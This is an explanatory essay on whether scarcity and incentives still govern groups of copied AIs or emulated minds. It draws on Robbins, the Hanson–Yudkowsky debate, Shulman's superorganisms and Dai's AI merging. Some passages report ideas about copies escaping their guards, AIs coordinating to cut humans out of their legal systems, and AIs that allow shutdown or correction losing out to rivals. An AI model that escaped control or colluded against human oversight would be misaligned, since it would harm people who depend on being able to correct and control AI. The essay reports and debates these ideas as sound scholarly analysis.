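# Do scarcity and incentives still govern agents that act as groups?

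## The question and the concepts it depends on

Economics is the study of how agents choose when they cannot have everything they want. Textbooks mostly explain its models with examples of separate people, such as a shopper comparing prices, a worker weighing a wage against the effort, or an employer worrying that the worker is idling. People who write about advanced artificial intelligence have asked whether these models would still hold for agents that are less separate than humans. Copying an AI could produce a thousand workers that start with the same memories and values. Some writers expect such a group to act as one and leave self-interest behind. Some economists answer that scarcity and incentives do not depend on human psychology.

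Suppose a thousand copies of one translator have an archive of 50,000 pages to translate. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses workers of roughly this kind, software models of human brains that an owner could save, copy and delete. The copies all want the best possible translation of the archive, no matter which of them produces it. They run on rented hardware, and the rent covers 10,000 hours of computing time before a deadline. An hour of computing time is enough to translate four pages or check six. Translating the whole archive would take 12,500 hours, even without any checking.

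Much of ordinary economics does not apply to these copies. None of them needs a wage, because none wants anything a wage would buy. None will loaf while the others work, or object when another takes its place on the machine. But they must still decide how many hours to spend on checking, and a bad split leaves them with fewer of the pages they wanted. The question is which parts of economics still apply to them.

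One possible answer is that the copies have left behind their "monkey-level" motives, an informal name for the drives that evolution gave individual primates: food, status, mates and fear. A human translator who rushes a job to impress a colleague is acting on the drive for status. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach used a similar image in *EP 334 Worldviews*, a conversation with the podcast host Jim Rutt. He described money as a kind of artificial dopamine that strings "eight billion talking monkeys" into a global intelligence.

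The label is handy, but it makes it easy to confuse what an agent wants with what prevents the agent from getting it. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins imagined a community of pleasure-seekers whom a preacher converts to an ascetic life. The rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries for church masonry rises. The converts want different things, but they still have to divide their time between prayer and good works. Losing its monkey-level motives would similarly change what an agent wants, but how much else would change is an open question.

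### Scarcity, opportunity cost and preferences

A resource is scarce when using it for one purpose leaves less of it for another. If the copies spend an hour of machine time on checking, they have one hour less for translating.

Robbins defined economics as the science that studies "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". For him, a choice has an economic side only if the agent has several ends, its means are too limited to meet them all, the means could serve more than one of the ends, and the ends differ in importance. If any of these conditions is missing, the problem disappears or changes. Someone with two wants and ample time for both has nothing to economise. Manna from heaven may be scarce, but people who can neither trade nor save it have no decision to make about it. An agent with two equally important ends cannot choose between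 them, like the ass between two bundles of hay.

The translators seem to meet all four conditions. They seem to meet the first, which requires more than one end, even if all they ultimately want is a good translation. Robbins explained in a footnote that he meant proximate ends, which are stages on the way to whatever the agent ultimately wants. Getting the first letter right and getting the last letter right both serve the goal of a good translation, and they compete for the same hours.

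Although the definition mentions human behaviour, none of the four conditions is specific to humans. Robbins allowed that creatures might exist whose ends were so limited that every good was free to them, as air usually is to us. So a group could escape scarcity by wanting very little. In *Opportunity Cost*, Buchanan (2008) describes a full escape, in which nothing that anyone values is scarce and all demands of all persons in all periods can be met, and calls it a fantasy. A group with an open-ended goal, such as translating every archive there is, would be far from that situation.

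Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that an agent gives up. Henderson, in *Opportunity Cost*, uses the example of an evening at the cinema, which costs the ticket money plus the pleasure of the book one would otherwise have read at home. For the translators, an hour of checking costs four new pages, although no money changes hands. Whether the hour is worth it depends on how they value the two kinds of page. If a new page counts for twice as much as a checked one, an hour of translating is worth eight units against six for checking. If the two count equally, checking wins by six to four. (Economists call the gain from having one more hour its shadow price, and it exists whether or not anyone sells hours.)

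That calculation needs preferences, meaning an agent's ranking of alternatives. The copies might prefer a rough version of the whole archive to a polished version of half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparisons of the form "A prefers X to Y", where A can be an individual or a collective. Earlier economists had tied choice to the pursuit of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should settle for rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices alone, a step that most economists have not taken. Even if preferences are more than choices, an agent can have them without hunger, vanity or fear. But it must have something that counts as an evaluation, and philosophers still argue about whether preferences, as economists use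 the term, are mental states.

### Incentives, levels and shared goals

An incentive is a difference in what an agent gains or loses, judged by its own goals, depending on what it does. Suppose the archive's owner promises 2,000 more hours of computing if the first 20,000 pages arrive early. The translators would then have an incentive to start with the easy letters, although none of them gets anything for itself.

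The phrase "by its own goals" matters because people often use "incentive" to mean money. Robbins argued that a small bounty on a product that competing firms make tends to raise output, even if the producers care about other things too, as long as money plays some part in their valuations. He added that a very small change may go unnoticed and have no effect. It follows that the incentives that work on an agent depend on its motives. An agent that gave money no weight would ignore the bounty, but it could still respond to an offer of something it did value.

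A level of organisation is the scale at which something is treated as one agent, such as a cell, a person, a firm or a colony. A firm bids for a contract at one level while its employees compete for promotion at the level below. The term comes from biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018), levels are usually layers of parts and wholes, from atoms up to the biosphere, but no general definition is widely accepted. Some philosophers now identify levels only case by case. That is probably good enough for economics, where the useful test is whether treating the group as a single chooser helps predict what it does.

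A group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. If three people rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so the group's preferences are circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a stamp collector who has circular preferences and pays ten cents for each swap. A dealer can keep trading with her until her money runs out. Majority voting cannot produce such a circle if everyone in the group holds the same consistent ranking, which is one reason why a group of like-minded copies looks more like a single agent than a parliament does.

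Copies do not necessarily have a shared goal. A group has a shared goal when every member ranks outcomes in the same way, including outcomes for itself. Copy 17 and copy 18 have a shared goal if both prefer that 17 stops and 18 continues, perhaps because 18 has read more of the archive. If each copy instead wants "that I keep running", they would describe their desire in the same words, but each wants a different copy to run, so they are rivals when the machine has room for only one.

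Economists' term "team" comes close to the idea of a shared goal, but they use it inconsistently. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who in 1972 defined a team as an organisation whose members have "only common interests". It also quotes Bengt Holmström, who in 1982 loosely defined a team as a group of people whose productive inputs are related. A football squad whose players are seeking transfers to other clubs is a team under Holmström's definition but not under Marschak and Radner's. Findings about teams in Holmström's sense are therefore, taken alone, weak evidence of what a shared goal would do.

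### Three claims that come apart

People who argue that economics does or does not carry over to groups are often defending different claims:

1. scarcity persists at higher levels;
2. there are still incentives on the group;
3. there are still incentives within the group.

Incentives on the group are payoffs the group faces as a whole, from its surroundings or its rivals. The translators face one if the archive's owner will give next year's work to a cheaper group. Incentives within the group are payoffs that differ between members and can set them against each other or against the group. The translators would face these if the copy that reported the most difficult letters got the most running time, and each copy cared about its own running time.

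A little notation shows why one can accept that scarcity persists at higher levels and that there are still incentives on the group, and yet deny that there are still incentives within the group. Let F be the set of outcomes that the group can reach with the resources it has, and let u_i(x) be the value that member i places on outcome x. Scarcity is a fact about F: the outcome in which every page is both translated and checked lies outside it. An incentive on the group exists when different actions by the group lead to outcomes that it values differently. For members to pull against each other, there must be two members i and j, and two outcomes x and y in F, such that

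u_i(x) > u_i(y) and u_j(y) > u_j(x).

If the agents share a goal, u_i and u_j rank all outcomes the same way, so the two inequalities cannot both hold. But F remains as small as it was, and the archive's owner can still hire someone else.

Economists accept this. Theodore Groves, in *Incentives in Teams* (1973), wrote of the standard team model that "there is no incentive problem since there is no conflict of interest". Each translator still has an incentive in the basic sense that its choices affect an outcome it cares about, but it has no payoff that would draw it away from what the others want.

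Incentives on the group are also easy to confuse with selection. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two layers, a slow outer one in which death or bankruptcy removes failures and a fast inner one of learning or planning. Bankruptcy will remove a group of translators that wastes its hours, whether or not its members mind. It is an incentive only if failing would set back the group's own goals, for example by losing it the chance to translate the next archive. For most goals one can think of, selection and incentives go together, because a group that no longer exists can't pursue its goals.

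### The two positions

Some people expect shared values to replace incentives. They argue that human institutions spend heavily on wages, contracts, supervision and punishment because people want different things. On this view, copies with a shared goal could do without most of this, and would accept being paused or deleted when that served the group. Shulman holds a similar view about groups of copied minds, though in his account rival lineages still bid against each other for hardware. The careful form of the position therefore denies only that incentives remain within the group. Looser versions, in which advanced agents outgrow economics, would also have to deny the other two claims.

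The economic argument is that any agent has limited means and faces consequences, whatever it wants, and that a model of its choices need not assume it is human. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008) that, to a first approximation, economists usually cannot tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he also doubted that values are easy to share, or that sharing them improves a group's coordination as much as Shulman supposed. This second argument directly concerns incentives within the group. It is a claim about how often real groups will share a goal, which no definition can settle.

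Each claim needs different evidence. Whether scarcity persists at higher levels is mostly a question for formal theory, though one must also check that some resource does run short. To test whether incentives still act on the group, one can observe whether whole colonies, firms or teams change their behavior when their surroundings reward something different. To test for incentives within the group, one can observe members whose private payoffs differ, such as cells in a body, workers in a colony, spouses, members of a commune or volunteers in a laboratory. Teams of AI agents are the closest match to the thousand translators, but their goals are hard to establish. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that machine learning routinely leaves the goals of such agents opaque, so an observer cannot assume that two copies of one model share a goal in the strict sense.

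A group can do badly without any conflict, which makes all of this evidence easy to misread. In Radner (2018), the members of a team have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Suppose copy 17 has found out that a bundle of letters is a forgery, and copy 18, unaware of this, spends fifty hours translating it. From outside, this looks much like a bored employee wasting time. An experimenter could tell the two apart by changing copy 18's information and its incentives separately. If the waste stops once copy 18 learns what copy 17 knows, the cause was a lack of information. Motive was the cause if copy 18 knows about the forgery and carries on until someone changes what it gets out of the work.

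## The argument that shared values replace incentives, and the economist's reply

Hanson's remark that economists usually cannot tell AIs from humans in their models was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the same blog, Overcoming Bias. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to their exchange, the two argued there in late 2008 and again on stage at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. They argued mostly about how suddenly AI might overtake people, but the debate also raised the question of whether economic models would fit AIs at all.

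Yudkowsky complained that Hanson filled his analyses with "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only cheaper and more numerous. He wanted to know what happens when someone opens the boxes and redesigns the minds inside. In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, for example, the two disagreed about economists' habit of using a single number for labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed of thought and training. Yudkowsky replied that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. He thought a hundred times as many researchers would achieve something quite different from the same researchers working a hundred times as long. The translators could run into the same problem, because one copy running a thousand times faster would remember every letter it had read, whereas each of a thousand copies would know only the letters it had read itself.

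Hanson found the complaint odd, because economists usually hear that their models contain too little humanity. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* he listed the usual starting assumptions: agents are identical and risk-neutral, live forever, know everything, make no mistakes and keep every deal. Physicists similarly assume frictionless surfaces. Economists then add death, ignorance or spite when leaving these out would mislead them. For AIs, Hanson suggested adding copies, backups and variable speeds, and perhaps a trade in parts of minds. AIs might also reveal their inner workings to prove they meant to keep a promise.

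Hanson's starting assumptions include that agents have "selfish material stable desires". The simplest economic agent is therefore hardly human, but it is selfish, unlike a member of a group with a shared goal. Hanson counted altruism among the refinements economists can add when needed. His reply therefore answers the charge that economists assume human psychology without saying so, but it doesn't show that their results for selfish agents hold for unselfish ones.

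### How much policing selfish agents need

Yudkowsky had also claimed that if humans were genuinely selfish, the economy would collapse or have to spend vastly more on policing itself. Hanson thought that selfish creatures would need somewhat more policing but that a global economy would survive, though neither gave a figure.

In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that AIs are "more like economic agents than humans are", which may surprise people who cite him against economics. His remark about selfishness concerned creatures with human attention spans, which have serious agency problems because whoever acts on their behalf can pursue other aims while they are looking elsewhere. An AI that could watch all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code would have far less trouble with this. He feared that such AIs would find it easy to coordinate and would cut humans out of their legal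 systems. An economist could accept this prediction about the cost of enforcement without giving up any economics.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to the question of scarcity when they argued about diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra unit of effort to achieve less than the last. Yudkowsky observed that in human economies much of this comes from poor incentives, unwieldy organisations and regulation, problems that would not plausibly carry over to a single mind. Hanson answered that agents take the easiest gains first. Both points can be true. If the translators begin with the clearest handwriting, they will produce fewer pages per hour later on, even if none of them shirks.

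### Working from a saved peak

Shulman's 2010 paper, published by the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, contains the most detailed argument that shared values would replace incentives. Shulman starts from the fact that people work unevenly because they get tired, bored and distracted, and need sleep. The owner of an emulated brain, or emulation, could save its state at regular intervals and find the moment at which it worked best. For each short task, the owner would start a copy from that moment, let it finish, delete it and give the hardware to a fresh copy. For a longer job, the owner would let one copy learn what the job required, save it again, and start copies from that version to do the parts.

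Shulman estimated that this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose it only doubles the translators' speed, to eight pages translated or twelve checked in an hour. Translating the archive then takes 6,250 hours instead of 12,500, which leaves 3,750 of the 10,000 rented hours for checking, enough for 45,000 of the 50,000 pages. The copies still have to choose which 5,000 pages to leave unchecked. If each copy runs for an hour, the job also involves 10,000 deletions.

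Workers who cared about their own survival would try to escape, whereas members of a superorganism, in Shulman's account, would let others replace them. He gave several reasons why a human mind might agree to this. People who share the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity matters more than personal identity might see being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the original body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman noted that the survey asked only about one's own successor, whereas the copies in his scheme must also give way to siblings. Other people might value their own survival and still give it up for a cause,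 as a soldier does.

He also gave an argument that requires no unusual philosophy. Suppose emulation A cares only about its own future selves and is about to split into B and C. It cares equally about both, so it does best if B and C care equally about each other. A selfish original therefore has an incentive to make its copies unselfish towards one another, if it knows how. This would remove the rivalry between copies 17 and 18, who each wanted to be the one that kept running.

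In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that property, contract and trade would capture most of these gains cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, without shared values. Emulations have a further advantage because they can agree to the terms of their lives before they exist. An emulation would accept that it starts with certain resources and that its life ends when it can no longer pay to keep running. Owners would select minds that accept such deals peacefully, but Hanson thought this would take much less selection than producing minds devoted to a superorganism.

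Contracts of this kind leave an incentive problem when the copy is due to be stopped. The original signs before the copying, when it has little at stake, but an hour later the copy has a life to lose and may wish it had never signed. If the copy runs on a sealed machine, its wishes hardly matter, because the owner can stop the program. But a copy that needs the internet for its work might escape, so somebody has to guard it. Loyalty is worth more when escape is possible, so whether Hanson's contracts or Shulman's loyal copies work better probably depends on how secure the hardware is and what work the copies do.

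### Loyalty tests, resets and specialisation

The saved peak would raise output once, but Shulman expected more from experiments on training. An owner could subject thousands or millions of copies of one worker to different methods of education, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. The owner could do the same with software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, though a few might help. Some successful methods would work only on the mind in which they were found. The more common such methods are, the bigger the cumulative lead of a lineage (a family of copies from one original) that is willing to undergo these experiments.

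The owner could use the same techniques to obtain workers with known motives. Every copy of a saved mind starts with the same loyalties, which the owner can examine through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Experience might later change a copy's values, so Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state.

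Hanson objected that this restricts learning. Copies that work on different tasks adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An owner who allows only one version must choose the one that does best on average, which may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A translator with months of practice on legal deeds would translate them better than the general version, but its values could also drift during those months.

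Shulman suggests saving a copy again after it has learned something, which reduces the waste but does not remove this conflict. If the owner goes back to Monday's version, Tuesday's lessons are lost, but keeping Tuesday's version also keeps any change in values from that day, so the loyalty tests have to start again. The owner must also test another saved mind for each extra specialist.

Specialisation would not conflict with shared values if a mind's values could be separated from its skills. Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured values as a small file that an engineer could install unchanged in every part of a large system. Hanson doubted that values in large minds can generally be separated so easily. If parts of a system adapt separately to local conditions, their values may change separately too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. His doubt seems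 reasonable for emulated brains, since nobody designed the brain to keep its values in one place. But if an artificial mind were built with a separate store of goals, its copies might be able to specialise to any degree and still keep the same goals.

Hanson's objection to the loyalty tests is less convincing. He argued that genetic and cultural evolution has long shaped human minds for loyal teamwork, so pushing them closer to a "borg" ideal, after the hive-minded aliens of *Star Trek*, would make them worse in some other way, perhaps less mentally agile. But evolution could not put the same saved person through a million staged temptations, as Shulman's tests could, and it often favored people who were loyal only while someone was watching. There may well be a tradeoff of the kind Hanson describes, but the history of human teams is weak evidence of its size.

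He also pointed out that a brain has better-integrated values than a family or a species, and that a team or firm has better-integrated values than a nation. Successful systems often enforce a good deal of loyalty at small scales and achieve much less at large ones. This evidence comes from groups that have existed so far, whose members differed in their genes, upbringing or both. A thousand copies of one mind would start without those differences, though they would acquire others as they worked.

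Hanson conceded part of this in a note added to the post. He expected that in a market for emulated labour, all the workers doing some range of tasks would be copies of the same intensely trained mind. These copies would find it easier to agree on values, and could "coordinate a bit better because of that fact". He saw no particular reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales. His concession therefore covers the thousand translators, but he and Shulman disagree about how much such copies would gain from sharing values, and about whether whole economies would ever work this way.

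### Competition and war

Shulman used ordinary economics to argue that useful superorganisms would become dominant. As long as renting hardware costs less than a skilled emulation can earn, somebody will make more copies. Wages fall and hardware prices rise until a worker earns just enough to keep running. In such a market, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware, and workers who depend on wages can no longer pay for the hardware they need to run.

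Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from their own improvements. A lineage that has paid for costly experiments earns little if the improved worker multiplies freely and drives down its own wage. Copies with stable shared values could limit their own reproduction, whereas an ordinary firm would need patents and courts. Hanson replied that superorganisms would still need property rights against outsiders, because copies of other minds might rob or enslave them. He argued that once a legal system exists for that purpose, applying it within a lineage costs little compared with keeping the lineage's values aligned.

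A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thought a ban would be hard to maintain. If an economy of emulations doubles every few weeks, a country that allows superorganisms could quickly gain overwhelming economic and military power over one that does not. To illustrate the military advantage, he imagined two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death if their side struck first. A superorganism would consider the loss no worse than the everyday deletion of copies, since it could build new hardware from the spoils and run new copies on it.

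Retaliation deters the individuals in this example because they care about themselves. The superorganism would still weigh the attack, but it would consider the hardware it would lose, the spoils it would gain and the chance that the strike fails. If retaliation destroyed a chip factory that the superorganism could not rebuild, attacking might not be worthwhile. Hanson accepted that coordination brings huge gains in war, but he questioned how much value sharing those gains require.

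In the 2008 debate, Hanson and Shulman had already argued about how such a group would gamble. Hanson took a lineage's long-run success to be the product r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N, where each r is the factor by which its resources grow or shrink in one period. He argued that selection then favours lineages that act as if they valued the logarithm of each factor, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. A war might, for example, double a group's resources with probability one half and otherwise cut them to a quarter. The average result is 1.125 times the starting amount, so a group that cares only about averages will fight. But a group with logarithmic preferences will refuse, because one win and one loss together leave it with half of what it had (2 × ¼ = ½).

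Shulman believed that groups which cared directly about their final share would win. For them, a 1% chance of taking everything within reach is as good as a guaranteed 1% of it. He was thinking of a finite contest with a last battle, rather than repeated gambles, which eventually ruin a lineage. Hanson answered that selection could never have prepared anyone for a last battle, since none had happened before. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson on the logarithmic rule for repeated choices whose effects multiply, but denied that evolution would make future agents maximise log population.

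All three treated the lineage as a single decision-maker with its own incentives. Hanson concluded that selection should make creatures "completely indifferent to within-lineage tournaments", because the lineage does equally well whichever relative wins. Shulman wanted his copies to have a similar attitude. Hanson's later objections are mostly about what it would take to produce and maintain that attitude in actual minds.

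### Merging instead of trading

Shulman's copies start out with the same values, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a way for AIs with different values to end up with the same ones. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, since the larger company has more employees with aims of their own. Two AIs could avoid agency costs as well by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (the numerical scores they give to outcomes), checking its design once, and handing over everything they own.

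A worked example shows what merging would and would not change. Suppose that one AI has 6,000 hours of computing and wants only to translate letters, while another has 4,000 hours and wants only to translate diaries. Each spends a tenth of its hours on bargaining and on guarding against the other, which leaves 5,400 hours for letters and 3,600 for diaries. If they merge, the single check costs 200 hours and the new AI has 9,800 to use. Let both kinds of work have diminishing returns, so that the value of h hours is ln h. The new AI then chooses h_L and h_D to maximise

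w ln h_L + (1 − w) ln h_D, subject to h_L + h_D = 9,800.

The solution is h_L = 9,800w, so the weight w is the share of the hours that goes to letters. With w = 0.6, letters get 5,880 hours and diaries 3,920, and both of the original AIs are better off. The same is true for any w between about 0.55 and 0.63. Within that range, any extra hours for one side still come from the other. The AIs must therefore settle who gets the 800 hours they save before they merge, while they still want different things.

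Merging would thus end the conflict but require one last negotiation. Dai later argued that enforcing deals is usually a bigger problem than striking them. Large companies, in his example, suffer from shirking and infighting because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. That may be right about companies, but merging AIs would still have to check more than the new AI's design. An AI that secretly kept some hardware and a copy of itself could enjoy its share of the merged AI's work while still pursuing its old goal.

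Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily in this way. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves might instead all adopt a common utility function, with a trusted third party to verify the change. He noticed that this process could stop when two such groups remain, because no third party would be left to verify it.

Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Hanson had argued that people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than about what they value, just as someone choosing a country to retire to mostly wants it to respect property. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, humans could live well on their savings. Dai replied that AIs that can merge have no reason to use laws among themselves, so the protection would not last. He added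 that an AI built to let humans shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that wasn't, and might lose out to rivals that could merge easily.

Hanson called the claim that AIs would be vastly better at coordinating implausible on its face. Dai pointed to merging as a specific mechanism. He also challenged Hanson's earlier statement that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Most real-world coordination costs seemed to him to come from differences in values, so he asked what the other obstacles were. He argued more generally that designers, or evolution, will eventually explore many more kinds of mind than biology has, and will favour those that coordinate well because coordination wins contests. Dai allowed that good coordination might require sacrificing something else designers want, such as the agility Hanson had raised, but he did not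 expect this by default. Neither of them had a way to measure how much would be sacrificed.

### Singletons and agents made of people

A group that has absorbed or subdued all its rivals would be a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its territory. A democracy, a dictatorship or one dominant AI could qualify.

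Singletons and superorganisms remove different incentives, though people easily confuse them. The members of a superorganism do not work against each other, even if the group has many rivals. A singleton has no serious rivals, but its members may quarrel constantly. A world government that taxed reluctant citizens would be a singleton, but it would still have many ordinary incentive problems and a limited supply of energy and land to divide.

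Shulman thought superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form, but his proposal for forming one relies heavily on incentives. Two groups that distrust each other would enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. Each inspector could independently warn the rest of the world of a violation. Messages would have to be short and public, to prevent hidden codes, and the teams would regularly return to a saved state so that nobody could carry military secrets home. These precautions make sense only because the two groups do not share a goal. Shulman expected groups to accept such arrangements to escape unlimited competition, which could force them to adopt risky changes to their own minds.

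Joscha Bach's view of humans as parts of larger agents seems to move further away from economics. He told Rutt that people are "multicellular at this next level", forming families, companies and nations that act as agents in their own right. A member of a family asks what the family needs from them, rather than what they could get from it, as an outsider would. When groups deal with each other, each has to justify its purposes to the other, and Bach thinks this pushes people towards ever larger shared purposes.

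Yet Bach does not expect shared purpose to be enough on its own. In the same conversation he said that agents with certain needs are very likely to discover money, and that people try to game it from every side, so it would break down without constant repair. He regards money as one incomplete signal among several, alongside academic titles and personal trust, and thinks something better may replace it. Rutt suggested attaching a special token to each resource, which buyers would need in addition to money, so they would face two prices.

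### Which claims are in dispute

Both sides accept that scarcity remains, since even Dai's merged AI has to divide its resources between the goals it inherited. Shulman and Dai also rely on incentives acting on the group, because they expect superorganisms and mergers to spread through competition between groups. A singleton would have no rivals, but it would still gain or lose by its own decisions.

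Shulman and Dai think that shared values could make incentives within a group disappear, and that such groups could become very large. Hanson accepts a modest version of this claim for workers copied from one mind. Beyond that, he expects keeping values aligned to cost more than contracts and policing.

Much of this is empirical, including whether conflict grows with a group's size or only with the differences between its members, and how much supervision people need when they believe in a common cause. Engineers could test whether an AI's values can be separated from its skills by training copies of one model on different tasks and checking whether their goals drift apart. Hanson's claim that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly doesn't need such a test, because a theorist can prove it by modeling cases like the forged letters.

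## Theory: what economics derives without assuming selfish individuals

Robbins defined economics by scarcity partly to replace an older definition, the study of the causes of material welfare, which Edwin Cannan and other English economists still used in the early 1930s. Under the older definition, Robinson Crusoe's activity is economic when he digs potatoes but not when he talks to his parrot. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins objected that Crusoe still has to divide twenty-four hours between the two. He added that the same conversations would earn Crusoe a living if he were rescued and went on the stage with the parrot.

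Robbins therefore took economics to be about one aspect of behaviour, how scarcity shapes it. He thought its general principles applied as much to a hermit, or to the executive of a communist society dividing labour between bread and circuses, as to people who trade. He called exchange a "technical incident", which causes most of the interesting complications but matters less than scarcity. He added that an isolated person like Crusoe and the communist executive would learn little from economists, because they could see their problem without help. That may be true of a choice between bread and circuses, but it is less plausible for an executive with thousands of projects.

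### One planner and a hundred hours

The copies translating the archive can take the role of the executive. Suppose they finish the archive with 100 hours of computing left and have two more projects, an index and a glossary. They agree that x hours on the index are worth 10√x and that y hours on the glossary are worth 20√y, in whatever unit they use to measure the edition's quality. The square roots give both projects diminishing returns, so the first four hours on the index are worth 20, and the next four add only about 8. The copies have no rivals, and nobody buys or sells hours.

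They want to maximise 10√x + 20√y, subject to x + y = 100. An even split is worth 212. At that point one more hour would add 0.71 to the index but 1.41 to the glossary, so they should move hours to the glossary until the last hour adds the same to both:

5/√x = 10/√y.

This makes y four times x, so the index gets 20 hours and the glossary 80, and the total rises to about 224. The last hour on either project now adds 5/√20, or about 1.12, which is the shadow price of an hour. The copies should therefore give up something worth 1 unit to get another hour, but not something worth 2. With 200 hours to divide, the shadow price would fall to 0.79. It would reach zero only if the copies had so many hours that one more would improve nothing.

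The shadow price can also help run the group. Suppose each project has its own manager, and the copy in charge of the machine has no time to study their plans. It announces a price of 1.12 units per hour and tells each manager to request the number of hours that maximises the project's value minus the total price of those hours. The index manager maximises 10√x − 1.12x and requests 20 hours, while the glossary manager requests 80. The copy in charge can find this price by trial and error. At a price of 1, the managers request 25 and 100 hours, which is too many. At 1.25, they request 16 and 64, which leaves 20 hours idle. No money changes hands, and biologists have used prices of this kind to model cells.

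Internal prices work this well only because both projects have diminishing returns. Suppose y hours on the glossary are worth y²/50, perhaps because a glossary is of little use until it is nearly complete. The best plan then gives the glossary about 98 hours and the index the other 2. But the glossary manager will ask for all 100 hours at any price up to 2 and for none at any higher price, so no price leads it to ask for 98. The hours are still as scarce as before, but the copy in charge has to compare the plans and choose one.

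### Buyers who choose at random

The managers in this example calculate perfectly. In 1962 the Chicago economist Gary Becker asked how much of the theory of demand would still hold if consumers did not calculate at all. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, describe his model of two extreme kinds of consumer. Impulsive consumers pick at random from everything they can afford. Inert consumers buy what they bought last time, if they still can.

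Suppose that many impulsive shoppers have $60 each and spend it all on onions at $2 a kilo and rice at $3. If their choices are spread evenly across the baskets they can buy for $60, the average shopper buys 15 kilos of onions and 10 of rice. If onions then go up to $3 and the shoppers choose in the same way, average onion purchases fall to 10 kilos, even though nobody has decided to economise in response to the price.

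Part of this fall happens because the shoppers have become poorer. Becker removed that effect by giving them enough extra money to afford the old average basket, $75 in this example. They then buy an average of 12.5 kilos of each, which is still fewer onions and more rice than before. Inert shoppers move in the same direction. One who used to buy only onions, 30 kilos of them, has to cut back because $75 now buys only 25, while one who bought only rice can keep buying the same amount.

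The result holds for averages. A single impulsive shopper may well buy more onions after the price rise, but across many shoppers such deviations cancel out. As Becker wrote, "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". His account of producers was looser. According to the blog post *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), it relied on the fact that firms cannot make losses forever. When the price of a product is high, more ways of producing it cover their costs, so more firms can stay in business, however their managers make decisions.

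Becker's argument establishes less than it may seem to. The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker's shoppers react to prices, but nothing in the model explains where the prices come from. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer point out that the argument supports the claim that markets are orderly, but not that they are efficient, because if people buy at random, there is no reason to think the onions go to the people who like them.

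An impulsive shopper has no goals in the model, so a change in price cannot be an incentive for her. When onions become more expensive, a crowd of such shoppers buys fewer of them because of scarcity alone. So if a group cuts back on something that has become expensive, we cannot conclude that its members care about the expense.

### Traders who bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder went further in 1993 by letting random traders set the prices. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the idea came from a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students had written trading programs and wanted one of his to compete against. He and Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code and ran a market of twelve copies of it.

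Gode and Sunder's experiments compared such programs with graduate business students. According to Ladley's (2012) *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, each market had twelve traders, split into buyers and sellers. Each buyer knew privately what a unit of the good was worth to her, and each seller knew what a unit would cost him. They traded in a continuous double auction, where buyers can call out bids and sellers can call out offers at any time, and a trade occurs as soon as a bid meets an offer. The students traded for four minutes at a time and the programs for thirty seconds. One kind of program named any price from 1 to 200 at random. The other also chose at random, but never named a price at which it would lose money. All three kinds of trader were tested under five different patterns of supply and demand.

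Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' combined gains as a share of the largest combined gains possible. The students and the programs with the no-loss rule both came close to 99%. The programs without the rule reached about 90% at best, and their prices did not settle. Sunder writes that he and Gode were so sure they had made a mistake that they spent months looking for bugs. They found many, but none that changed the result.

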